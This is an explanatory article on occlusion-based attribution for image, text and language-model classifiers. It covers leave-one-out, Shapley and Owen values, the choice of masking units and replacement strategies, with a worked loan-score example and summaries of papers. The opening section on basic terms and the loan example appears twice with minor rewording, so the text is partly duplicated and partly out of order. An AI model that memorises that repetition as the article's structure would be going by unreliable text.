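# Occlusion-based attribution for images, text and large language models

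## What an occlusion explanation measures, and why images and text are harder than tables

An occlusion explanation is an account of a single prediction by a machine-learning model. To produce one, an analyst hides parts of the input, runs the model again on what remains, and scores each part by how much the output changes. The analyst needs to run the model but not look inside it, so the same procedure works for a credit-scoring formula, an image classifier or a large language model.

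A typical use is to check whether a model gets its answers for good reasons. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. The accuracy figure did not reveal that its predictions rested partly on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

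### The basic terms

A *unit* is a piece of input that the analyst hides and scores as a whole. It is usually one column in a table, but it may be a square patch in an image, or a word or sentence in a text. A *mask* is a list with one entry for each unit, 1 if the unit is kept and 0 if it is hidden. Most models cannot run with part of their input missing, so the analyst fills the gap with a *replacement*, such as an average value, grey pixels, a blur or a placeholder word.

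Once the analyst has chosen the units, the replacement and the output to measure, each mask gives one number. The *value function* v(S) gives that number for each set S of kept units. An *attribution* is the score, calculated from values of v, that the explanation assigns to one unit for one output.

The simplest attribution is *leave-one-out*, the change in output when one unit alone disappears:

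leave-one-out score of unit i = v(all units) − v(all units except i)

The *Shapley value* comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who took part. Start with every unit hidden and reveal them one at a time. Each unit changes the output by some amount when its turn comes, and that amount can depend on which units came before it. The Shapley value of a unit is its average effect over all possible orders. With d units in total, the formula is

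φᵢ = Σ [s! (d − s − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain unit i, where s is the number of units in S and S ∪ {i} is S with i added. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units of S come before i. There are s! ways to arrange the units before i and (d − s − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, out of d! orders in total.

### A loan score with three columns

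Take an imaginary bank whose model scores an applicant from 0 to 100 using income, savings and missed payments. When the analyst hides a column, the average for past applicants takes its place. This applicant has a good income, large savings and a few missed payments, and scores 62. Three columns allow eight masks:

| Income | Savings | Missed payments | Score v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
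| 1 | 0 | 0 | 64 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 58 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 66 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 54 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 54 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 62 |

Leave-one-out uses only the last four rows. Without income the score falls from 62 to 54, so income gets 8. Savings also gets 8. Without the missed payments the score rises to 66, so that column gets −4.

For the Shapley values the analyst goes through all six orders and notes what each column adds when its turn comes:

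| Order of revealing | Income | Savings | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, savings, missed payments | 24 | 2 | −4 |
| Income, missed payments, savings | 24 | 8 | −10 |
| Savings, income, missed payments | 8 | 18 | −4 |
| Savings, missed payments, income | 8 | 18 | −4 |
| Missed payments, income, savings | 24 | 8 | −10 |
| Missed payments, savings, income | 8 | 24 | −10 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **16** | **13** | **−7** |
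| **Leave-one-out** | **8** | **8** | **−4** |

The Shapley values add up to 22, the gap between the model's output of 62 for this applicant and the 40 it gives when every column holds its average. This property is called *completeness*. The leave-one-out scores add up to only 12. Income and savings partly substitute for each other, so removing either one alone understates what the two contribute. Leave-one-out also gives income and savings the same score of 8, although income contributes more than savings when each is added first.

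If the bank lost only the income figure, the score would drop by 8, so I would not call the leave-one-out scores wrong.

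## What an occlusion explanation measures, and why images and text are harder than tables

An occlusion explanation concerns a single prediction by a machine-learning model. To produce one, an analyst hides parts of the input, runs the model again on what remains, and scores each part by how much the output changes. The analyst needs to run the model but not look inside it, so the same procedure works for a credit-scoring formula, an image classifier or a large language model.

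People often use occlusion explanations to check whether a model gets its answers for good reasons. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. Its predictions rested partly on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject, and this could not be seen from the accuracy alone. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

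### The basic terms

A *unit* is a piece of input that the analyst hides and scores as a whole. In a table it is usually one column. In an image it may be a square patch, and in a text a word or a sentence. A *mask* is a list with a 1 for each unit that is kept and a 0 for each unit that is hidden. Most models will not run with part of their input missing, so the analyst fills the gap with a *replacement*, such as an average value, grey pixels, a blur or a placeholder word.

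Once the analyst chooses the units, the replacement and the output to measure, each mask gives one number. The *value function* v(S) gives that number for each set S of kept units. An *attribution* is the score that the explanation assigns to one unit for one output, computed from values of v.

The simplest attribution is *leave-one-out*, the change in output when one unit alone disappears:

leave-one-out score of unit i = v(all units) − v(all units except i)

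The *Shapley value* comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who took part. Start with every unit hidden and reveal them one at a time. Each unit changes the output by some amount when its turn comes, and that amount can depend on which units came before it. The Shapley value of a unit is its average effect over all possible orders. With d units in total, the formula is

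φᵢ = Σ [s! (d − s − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain unit i. Here s is the number of units in S, and S ∪ {i} is S with i added. The fraction is the share of orderings of the d units in which exactly the units of S come before i. There are s! ways to arrange the units before i, (d − s − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, and d! orderings in total.

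### A loan score with three columns

Take an imaginary bank whose model scores an applicant from 0 to 100 using income, savings and missed payments. When the analyst hides a column, the average for past applicants takes its place. This applicant has a good income, large savings and a few missed payments, and scores 62. Three columns allow eight masks:

| Income | Savings | Missed payments | Score v(S) |
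|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 64 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 58 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 66 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 54 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 54 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 62 |

Leave-one-out uses only the last four rows. Without income the score falls from 62 to 54, so income gets an attribution of 8. Savings also gets 8. Without the missed payments the score rises to 66, so that column gets −4.

For the Shapley values the analyst goes through all six orders and notes what each column adds when its turn comes:

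| Order of revealing | Income | Savings | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, savings, missed payments | 24 | 2 | −4 |
| Income, missed payments, savings | 24 | 8 | −10 |
| Savings, income, missed payments | 8 | 18 | −4 |
| Savings, missed payments, income | 8 | 18 | −4 |
| Missed payments, income, savings | 24 | 8 | −10 |
| Missed payments, savings, income | 8 | 24 | −10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 16 | 13 | −7 |
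| Leave-one-out, for comparison | 8 | 8 | −4 |

The Shapley values add up to 22, the difference between the model's output of 62 for this applicant and its output of 40 when every column holds its average. This property is called *completeness*. The leave-one-out scores add up to only 12. Income and savings partly substitute for each other, so removing either one alone understates what they contribute together.

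The leave-one-out scores are still correct. If the bank lost only the income figure, the applicant's score would drop by 8. But it would be a mistake to read that 8 as income's entire contribution to the score.

### From tables to pictures and sentences

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko described the idea for tabular classifiers in 2008. They compared the probability of a class with its probability when one feature was unknown. They gave three ways to make a feature unknown: marking it as unknown, which few classifiers allow; retraining the model without it; or averaging the prediction over the values it might have taken.

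Their method removed one feature at a time. Two years later, Kononenko co-wrote a paper arguing against this, *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010). It considers the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if either input is 1. If you hide either input alone, the answer is still certain to be 1, so leave-one-out gives both inputs zero, even though together they determine the answer. If you hide both, the chance of a 1 falls to 3/4. The Shapley value splits this drop of 1/4 equally, giving each input 1/8.

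Image researchers used occlusion to find out whether a classifier locates the object or relies on the background. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square over pictures and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball".

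In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), Li, Monroe and Jurafsky erased single words from film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label. Some words had negative scores, meaning the model did better without them. One was "bonehead", in a review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

The two best-known tools, LIME and SHAP, date from the same period. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the paper with the newsgroup example, hides many random combinations of units and fits a *surrogate*, a simple model that the analyst interprets in place of the real one. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP a year later. It showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum with one term per unit. It also proved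 that only Shapley values meet three requirements for such a sum: the terms add up to the model's output, an absent unit gets zero, and a unit's score never falls when the model changes so that the unit contributes at least as much in every context.

### Three choices behind every method

By 2020 there were dozens of these methods, and their inventors often described them in very different terms. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 of them differ in only three choices: how the method removes features, which model behaviour it explains, and how it summarises each feature's effect. The choices are independent, so any combination gives a working method. The table lists the choices for some of the 26 methods.

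| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey square over an image | Constant value | One prediction | Remove one unit at a time |
| LIME for images | Default value, such as grey | One prediction | Weights of a linear surrogate |
| KernelSHAP | Values drawn from other data | One prediction | Shapley value |
| RISE | Zeros | One prediction | Average output when the unit is kept |
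| Permutation test | Values drawn from other data | Error over a whole dataset | Remove one unit at a time |

The choice of which behaviour to explain can change the heatmap considerably. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) examines a network's classification of a photograph for which the top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The heatmaps for the raw class scores looked much alike, since the same features identify any elephant. The heatmaps for the final probabilities, where the classes compete, showed that the ears distinguished the three classes.

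The scores also depend on how the outputs are summarized. RISE, a method for images, scores a unit by the average output over masks that keep it. On the loan table this gives income 61.5, savings 60 and missed payments 50. The ranking is right, but missed payments gets a large positive score even though it lowers the output in every combination. Gevaert and Saeys (2024) make the same objection in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, using a three-player game in which a player who always adds the same amount gets extra credit when a teammate becomes more productive.

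The uniqueness proof for Shapley values shows that only one set of scores satisfies the axioms for a given value function, but the analyst shapes that function by choosing what replaces a removed feature. If the bank had filled in the lowest income on file instead of the average, income would have received a higher Shapley value, and the new scores would still have satisfied the axioms. As Gevaert and Saeys point out, methods that satisfy the same axioms can contradict each other in practice.

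### What breaks when the input is large

Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating every possible mask. The network that Zeiler and Fergus tested took images of 224 by 224 pixels. If each of the 50,176 pixels is a unit, the number of possible masks has 15,105 digits. Cutting the image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels still leaves about 10⁵⁹ masks. Even 30 units allow more than a billion masks, which would take twelve days to evaluate at a thousand a second.

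Leave-one-out needs only one mask per unit, but it can also be slow. Zintgraf and colleagues moved a 10-by-10 window to every position in the image and tried ten replacements at each, which took about 460,000 model runs. One image took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the network. Faster hardware shortens that time, but it would not make it feasible to run the model on 10⁵⁹ masks.

Even if computation were no obstacle, the result would still be 50,176 numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that nobody can be expected to understand a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, even if every weight is shown. A single pixel also means very little. Zintgraf and colleagues were surprised to find that removing one had a measurable effect, but they found it hard to make sense of which pixels counted for the class and which against. Grouping pixels helps, though the size of the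 group affects the result. When Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) varied the size of a grey patch in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, the heatmap centred on the main subject only for the larger patches.

Neighbouring pixels also carry much the same information, which brings back the "1 OR 1" problem on a larger scale. If one pixel of a dog's fur is hidden, its value can be inferred from the pixels around it. Text has the same problem. If a review calls a film both "dreadful" and "pathetic", a classifier may need only one of the two words, and leave-one-out may assign almost no importance to either.

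Ancona and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a handwritten zero. They ranked its pixels by leave-one-out and by a *path method*, which adds up gradients while the input moves continuously from a reference to its actual value. Then they blanked the pixels, highest score first. Blanking by the leave-one-out ranking changed the output more at first, but after about 20 pixels the path method's ranking had the larger effect. Leave-one-out identified the pixels that mattered individually but missed some that mattered together. They also proved that none of the five methods they compared gives scores that add up correctly for groups of every size, unless the model behaves linearly.

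Occlusion also requires a definition of "missing". Even tables have no perfect one, since Lundberg and Lee note that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values. But a column means the same thing in every row, so an analyst can fill in a plausible income from another applicant. A pixel position has no fixed meaning, because the same spot may show sky in one photograph and a saxophone in the next. Zintgraf and colleagues tried replacing patches with ones from the same position in other images, and the resulting heatmaps gave too much weight to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours.

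A grey square isn't neutral either, because it adds something to the picture. Deleting a word can make a sentence ungrammatical or, if the word is "not", reverse its meaning. In all these cases, the output may change because the masked input is unusual rather than because information was removed.

### The steps of the task

Explaining a prediction about an image or a text means dealing with these difficulties in roughly this order:

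1. Choose the units to mask.
2. Choose what replaces the masked content.
3. Check whether the masks themselves distort the predictions, and correct for it if they do.
4. Turn the masked predictions into scores. With hundreds or thousands of units, this may require the assumption that only a few of them matter. The alternatives are to search for one small mask that decides the outcome, or to follow a continuous path instead of removing anything outright.
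5. For a language model, decide how to express a generated answer as a number that masking can change.
6. Test whether the scores match the model's behaviour.
7. Decide what the scores allow one to conclude.

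## Choosing the units to mask in images and text

The analyst first chooses how to divide the input into units. An explanation cannot show differences inside a unit, so smaller units give finer detail. But with smaller units, there are more to score, and hiding just one is less likely to change the output.

### Patches, superpixels and objects

A grid of square patches is the simplest option. On a 224-by-224 image, patches of 16 by 16 pixels make 196 units and patches of 32 by 32 make 49. The grid is the same for every image and needs no extra software. Some vision transformers also split their input into 16-by-16 patches, so the analyst can align the mask with the model's own patches. A grid of 196 patches shows roughly where the evidence lies, but a patch on the edge of a bird contains both feathers and sky, and its score does not separate the two.

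*Superpixels* instead follow the colours in the image, grouping neighbouring pixels that look alike. The usual algorithm is SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), which *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes as clustering on five numbers per pixel, three for colour and two for position. SLIC spreads k centres evenly over the image, assigns every pixel to the centre nearest in colour and position, moves each centre to the middle of its pixels, and repeats until the centres settle. The analyst sets k, often at a few hundred. The borders tend to run along the edges of objects. But because SLIC uses only colour and position, it may cut a striped shirt into a dozen units and merge a white cat with the white sofa underneath.

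A segmentation model, a neural network trained to outline objects, gives units that people recognise. The best known is Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM). *Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses SAM's outlines as units and estimates a Shapley value for each. An image usually has far fewer objects than superpixels. In *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024), SAM produced an average of 21 segments per photograph across 100 photographs. A score for "the dog" is easy to read, but it does not show whether the classifier relied on the dog's face or its fur.

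SAM's outlines need tidying before masking because they overlap and leave parts of the image uncovered. For example, SAM may outline both a car and its door. Knab and colleagues drop segments smaller than 500 pixels, arrange the rest in a tree with parts below wholes, keep the top level, and give any leftover area to the nearest segment. A newer version, *SAM 3* (Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025), takes a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every match. An analyst who suspects that a classifier relies on number plates could use it to make each plate a unit.

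### Do better outlines give better explanations?

Sun and colleagues tested their method on a ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Starting from a blank image, they restored the units in order of score and measured the area under the curve of the class probability. On ImageNet photographs their method reached 83.4, against 76.6 for LIME with superpixels. The two methods differ in scoring as well as in units, because Sun and colleagues replace LIME's linear surrogate with a small neural network that reuses the classifier's last layer. In separate runs, where the full method reached 81.8, a linear surrogate on the same SAM segments reached 78.1. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the surrogate.

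Knab and colleagues isolated the effect of the outlines better. They ran LIME with SAM and with four older segmentation algorithms, which they tuned to give about the same number of units. When they removed up to three top-scoring segments, the predicted class changed in 72 of 100 images with SAM, compared with 39 for SLIC and 44 for Watershed, the best of the older algorithms. The choice of algorithm mattered much less when they kept only those segments and hid everything else. The predicted class then stayed the same in 77 images with SAM, 74 with SLIC and 79 with Watershed. SAM may have done better in the removal test because removing one of its segments takes away the whole object, whereas removing a few superpixels leaves enough of it for the classifier to recognise.

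People clearly prefer object segments. In a study with 87 crowdworkers, explanations built on SAM scored 4.16 out of 5, and the next best scored 3.25. These ratings are weak evidence that the explanations describe the model accurately. A tidy outline around a dog looks convincing even if the classifier was using the grass, and Knab and colleagues themselves warn that an intuitive explanation may not reflect how the model works.

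Scanned documents are a harder test for units based on colour. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) explained the predictions of a ResNet-50 that sorts scanned pages into 16 types, such as invoices and budgets. Many pages in the collection carry an identification code that reveals the type, and Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier findings that classifiers rely on these codes for 25% to 50% of their predictions. They ran LIME with superpixels from the SLIC and Quickshift algorithms, with plain grids, and with the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text.

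Of 60 pages checked by hand, the text boxes ranked the code first on 15. On those same 15 pages, SLIC ranked the code among its top five units only five times. On the other ten, the code's average rank was about 39 and its lowest was 71st. SLIC drew the borders in the wrong places, so the code shared its unit with blank paper. It did not make too few units, since there were at least 71 on the page where the code ranked lowest.

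| Units | Agreement between repeated runs | Restoring units (higher is better) | Removing units (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4-by-4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, plus the rest of the page as one unit | 0.875 | 0.179 | 0.359 |

The table only partly supports Telnoff and colleagues' claim that the text boxes did well because they fit the structure of a document. The most stable explanations came from a grid of 16 squares that ignores the content of the page, which suggests that stability depends largely on having few units. The text boxes also lost most of their lead when the rest of the page became a unit that LIME could black out. The finding about the identification codes seems more solid.

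### How the units compare with other choices

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, recombined the components of several occlusion methods in more than 300 ways. Explaining predictions for 1,000 ImageNet photographs by three older convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) took close to a billion model runs. The units were either a 7-by-7 grid or about 49 SLIC superpixels. Because the masks faded out towards the border of each unit, Pihlgren and Främling could score each pixel separately by averaging the scores of the units around it, weighted by how strongly each unit's mask covered that pixel.

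To judge the results, they painted over each image in steps and took the average class probability when the least important pixels were covered first, minus the average when the most important were covered first. With LIME's scoring rule, the grid averaged 15.0 percentage points with one score per unit and 16.8 with one score per pixel, while SLIC averaged 17.4 and 18.2 respectively. Switching between the scoring rules of LIME, SHAP, RISE and prediction difference analysis (Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's method for tabular data) moved the average by only about one point.

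The number of masks mattered more than any of this. With random masks and RISE's rule, the measure rose from 16.0 at 50 masks to 22.9 at 400 and 25.6 at several thousand. The scoring rule also mattered a great deal when there were few masks. At 50 random masks, the measure was 6.8 with LIME and SHAP and 16.0 with RISE. So the conclusion in the title holds for averages over many set-ups, but not when only a few dozen runs are possible.

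Later comparisons change fewer things at once, and their results differ on how much the segmentation algorithm matters. *From Pixels to Perception* (2025) presents a model that selects some superpixels and classifies the image using only those. Replacing SLIC with Watershed, at a similar number of units, changed the model's accuracy by about half a percentage point on each of two datasets. But SLIC and Watershed both work from simple visual features, whereas the large differences in Telnoff's and Knab's experiments appeared when the new units followed text or objects.

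### Tokens, words, sentences and paragraphs

Text already comes in pieces of several sizes. An imaginary film review of 300 words might divide like this:

| Unit | Number of units | Possible masks | What one score hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword token | about 400 | about 10¹²⁰ | The word that the fragment belongs to |
| Word | 300 | about 10⁹⁰ | Phrases whose meaning depends on several words |
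| Sentence | 15 | 32,768 | Which words matter, and effects that cancel out |
| Paragraph | 4 | 16 | Almost everything except the rough location |

Language models process text as *subword tokens*, which are usually whole words when the word is common and fragments when it is rare. Tokens are the smallest units available for masking, but they are often a poor choice. If a model splits "unwatchable" into "un" and "watchable", masking only "un" changes criticism into mild praise. It usually makes more sense to mask all the tokens of a word together.

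Masking single words can expose a giveaway such as "Posting" in the newsgroup example. It works less well for "not bad", where neither word has the meaning of the pair. In *COCKATIEL*, Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) looked for recurring themes in texts that a classifier had sorted. They considered using whole texts, sentences and clauses as excerpts, but ruled out excerpts of one or two words because their meaning is typically "too unfocused" to explain anything. After finding the themes, they masked single words or clauses to find which ones expressed each theme.

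With sentences as units, the analyst can compute exact Shapley values for the review in only 32,768 runs. However, "The acting is superb but the plot is dreadful" may score close to zero, even though both halves strongly affect the classifier's output. Large units may be hard to avoid for long inputs. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) identifies input length as one of two main challenges in explaining generated text, and its method scores the input at more than one level.

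### Scoring large groups first

*Hierarchical grouping* is a way to get detail without scoring every small unit. The analyst arranges the input as a tree, scores the large groups at the top, divides only those that matter, and scores their parts. In the film review, the analyst could score the four paragraphs, then the four sentences of the most important paragraph, then the 20 words of the most important sentence. This takes 28 scores instead of 300.

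The procedure saves computation by not searching inside low-scoring groups. Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, state that their version, h-Shap, assumes that if an area of an image is uninformative, so are all the areas within it. This is reasonable when the question is whether an object appears somewhere in a picture, but it fails when effects within a group cancel out. In the loan example, savings had a Shapley value of 13 and missed payments had −7. If the analyst treats the two columns as one group, the group gets 6. With slightly different numbers, it would get 0 and the procedure would never test the columns separately.

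### The Owen value

Once units belong to groups, there is also the question of how to share out the credit. The *Owen value*, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, is the Shapley value with a restriction on the orders. It averages a unit's effect only over those orders in which the members of each group arrive one directly after another. Suppose there are m groups and unit i belongs to a group of g units. Then

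Ωᵢ = Σ Σ [h! (m − h − 1)! / m!] × [s! (g − s − 1)! / g!] × [v(H ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(H ∪ S)]

The outer sum runs over every set H of h other groups, each present as a whole. The inner sum runs over every set S of s other units from i's group. The scores still satisfy completeness.

The restriction removes many masks. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six units in the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}. The Owen value of unit 1 is a weighted average of eight differences, compared with 32 for the Shapley value, because units 3, 4 and 5 are either all present or all absent.

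It can also change the scores. For example, a model might have three units, A, B and C, and output 1 when at least two are present and 0 otherwise. Whatever order the units are added in, the output switches to 1 when the second is added, so that unit gets the credit. Each unit is second in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3.

If A and B are now grouped, only four orders keep them together: ABC, BAC, CAB and CBA. A is second in two of these and B in the other two. C is always first or last, so it gets no credit. The Owen values are 1/2 for A, 1/2 for B and 0 for C.

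The model treats the three units identically, so the zero comes entirely from the grouping. If the analyst had grouped B with C, A would have received the zero. A grouping is therefore an assumption about the input that affects the attributions.

The grouping does not always change the scores. For the three loan columns, the Owen values equal the Shapley values under any grouping, because the loan table contains only the effects of single columns and *interactions* between two columns, meaning joint effects that differ from the sum of the separate ones. Both values split an interaction between two units equally. They can differ only when three or more units interact, as in the majority example. Image classifiers and language models probably have many such interactions, so it is worth repeating the calculation with a different grouping to see which scores change.

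### Building the tree for an image

Text divides naturally into a tree of paragraphs, sentences and words, but an image does not, so the SHAP software builds a tree by repeatedly halving the picture along its longer side. Each half needs a score both with the other half visible and with it hidden, so the number of model runs roughly quadruples with every level. A formula derived by Rashid and colleagues gives 170 model runs for a full tree with 16 regions and 43,690 for one with 256. The software therefore works within a fixed number of model runs and keeps splitting the region with the largest total score.

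Rashid and colleagues keep that search but build the tree from the image itself. Starting from single pixels, they repeatedly merge the two neighbouring regions with the lowest merging score, which rises with the colour range, area and perimeter of the merged region. The top few splits are then more likely to separate an object from its background, which leaves more model evaluations for detail. When 20 graduate students ranked four kinds of heatmap for four images, they put this one first in 51% of cases and SHAP's halving method first in 6%. Its lead over LIME was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.09).

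Neither tree depends on the model. *Explaining with trees* (Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman) builds its tree from the network under study, so regions can reflect the network's behaviour as well as what people see. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, February 2026) finds small segments by edge detection, runs the model on each segment alone, and merges neighbours with similar outputs, typically through four or five levels. It then computes Owen values on the resulting tree.

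Zhou and colleagues want every tree to satisfy what they call the *positive T-property*. If the model assigns a segment to a category, it must also assign the larger segment around it to that category. For example, if it classifies a region showing a dog's face as "dog", it should classify the region showing the whole animal as "dog" too. They point out that a grid can break this rule, since a larger square may add enough clutter to change the prediction.

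Their proof that O-Shap's trees obey the rule assumes that the output for a merged segment is the average of the outputs for its parts, which need not be true of a neural network. The rule also doesn't determine which grouping to use. In the majority example, grouping A with B and grouping B with C both satisfy it, but C gets 0 with the first grouping and 1/2 with the second.

The experiments compare O-Shap with six other methods on ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50. These are the results for O-Shap and two of its closest relatives:

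| Measure | O-Shap | SHAP | h-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object's outline | 0.338 | 0.278 | 0.225 |
| Concentration of the heatmap on the object | 0.569 | 0.566 | 0.478 |
| Match with the object's bounding box | 0.471 | 0.615 | 0.494 |
| Seconds per image | 2.52 | 3.65 | 0.48 |

O-Shap follows object outlines best, but SHAP scores much higher on bounding boxes and h-Shap is about five times as fast. The first three measures compare the heatmap with the object's position, which is the right answer only if the classifier relies on the object. Zhou and colleagues also ran the Owen value on a grid and on SLIC superpixels to show that O-Shap's advantage comes from its tree, but they give only example heatmaps for that comparison. Their measurements compare O-Shap with other complete methods but don't show how much of its advantage comes from the T-property.

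## Choosing what replaces the masked content

An attribution compares the actual input with an altered one, so its meaning depends on the alteration. Suppose a classifier's probability of "dog" falls by 0.3 when a grey square covers the dog's face. The face then has an attribution score of 0.3 relative to a grey square, but its score might be 0.8 relative to a cat's face.

The analyst first decides whether to leave a gap or fill it. If the gap needs filling, the next decision is between one fixed replacement and an average over several, and then whether those several should fit the content that remains. Each option answers a different question about the model:

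| Option | What the score tells | For images | For text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a gap | How the output changes without the unit | Drop patches from a vision transformer | Delete the word, or block attention to it |
| One fixed replacement | How it changes if this particular content stands there | Grey, dataset mean, blur | Placeholder token, zero embedding |
| Samples that ignore the rest | How it changes if the unit is typical of the dataset | Patches from other photographs | Words from other texts |
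| Samples that fit the rest | How it changes if the unit is whatever usually goes with the rest | Generative infilling | Words proposed by a language model |

### Leaving a gap

Most text classifiers accept inputs of any length up to a limit, so the analyst can delete a word. Deletion adds nothing foreign to the text, but it moves the later words forward one place and may break the grammar. *Attention masking* keeps the words in their places. Attention is the step in which a transformer passes information between tokens, and the analyst blocks it so that the hidden token's information doesn't reach the others.

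With a vision transformer, the analyst can remove image patches instead of replacing them. The network turns each patch into a token with its position attached, so the analyst can drop some tokens and run it on the rest. This avoids errors caused by a grey replacement square, although the network may never have been trained on incomplete images. A standard convolutional network needs a full rectangle of pixels, so the analyst has to replace the masked ones.

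### Fixed replacements

Images are usually masked with a constant colour. Preprocessing normally subtracts the dataset's average colour, which for ImageNet is close to mid-grey, so "zeros", "mean" and "grey" often mean nearly the same colour. Masking with a constant colour can't measure the importance of anything that already has that colour, since covering part of a grey elephant with a grey square changes little in the image.

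Blurring avoids hard edges, but Covert and colleagues argue that it does not fully remove a feature, since the output still depends on the original content. Large, smooth objects such as mountains remain visible after blurring. Random noise hides the original colours but adds a texture that natural photographs rarely contain.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, measured how much evidence each replacement leaves. They took 1,000 photographs of birds, filled in the bird's outline in four ways, and counted how many the Inception-v3 classifier still classified correctly. One way used an *inpainter*, a neural network trained to fill holes in pictures.

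| What fills the bird's outline | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| The original bird | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Blur did worst. In a separate test on 2,000 images, blurring the whole picture still left the correct class with an average probability of 0.32. Noise had the lowest figure, but it is not necessarily the best replacement, because its strange texture may push the classifier towards another class even if the bird's features remain.

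For text, the analyst can replace a word with the mask token, the token for unknown words, or the padding token that normally fills up short texts. The analyst can also set the word's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, to zero. In a paper, replacing words "with zero" may mean using the padding token rather than a zero embedding, because the padding token is number zero in the vocabulary of BERT, a language model trained to guess missing words.

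Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, did not test the mask token, because the classifiers they explained never saw it during training. They show that padding can produce misleading attributions. A classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive, which fell to 0.890 when the padding token replaced the second comma. Leave-one-out would attribute 0.089 to the comma, although it has nothing to do with the sentiment.

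### The three standard value functions

Write x_S for the actual content of the kept units S, u for any content the hidden units might have, and f for the model's output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list three standard value functions, which in this notation are:

- One fixed reference r: v(S) = f(x_S, r)
- Independent average: v(S) = Σ p(u) f(x_S, u)
- Conditional average: v(S) = Σ p(u | x_S) f(x_S, u)

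The sums run over all possible u. The weight p(u) is the share of all inputs in which the hidden units have content u, and p(u | x_S) is that share among inputs whose kept content is x_S. In the loan example, the average income can serve as a fixed reference. The independent average is the mean of the model's scores over the incomes of randomly chosen applicants. The conditional average uses only the incomes of applicants with the same savings and missed payments.

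The two averages differ only in their weights. If the units are independent, the kept units carry no information about the hidden ones, so p(u | x_S) equals p(u) and the averages agree. Even then, a fixed reference r generally gives a different number. It matches the independent average if the model is a weighted sum of its inputs and r is the dataset mean.

In images and text, neighbouring units can often be predicted from one another, so p(u | x_S) can be far from p(u) and the two averages can differ widely. The independent average is easy to estimate by copying content from other inputs. The conditional average is harder to estimate because no dataset contains many photographs with exactly the same kept pixels, so in practice a generative model has to supply the missing content.

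### Filling images from their context

*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) used an inpainter this way in FIDO, a method that searches for a small set of pixels that preserves the prediction when the inpainter fills in the rest. To test the replacements, they hid random pixels, which should not remove much evidence. The probability of the correct class stayed much higher with generative infilling than with the mean colour, blur or noise.

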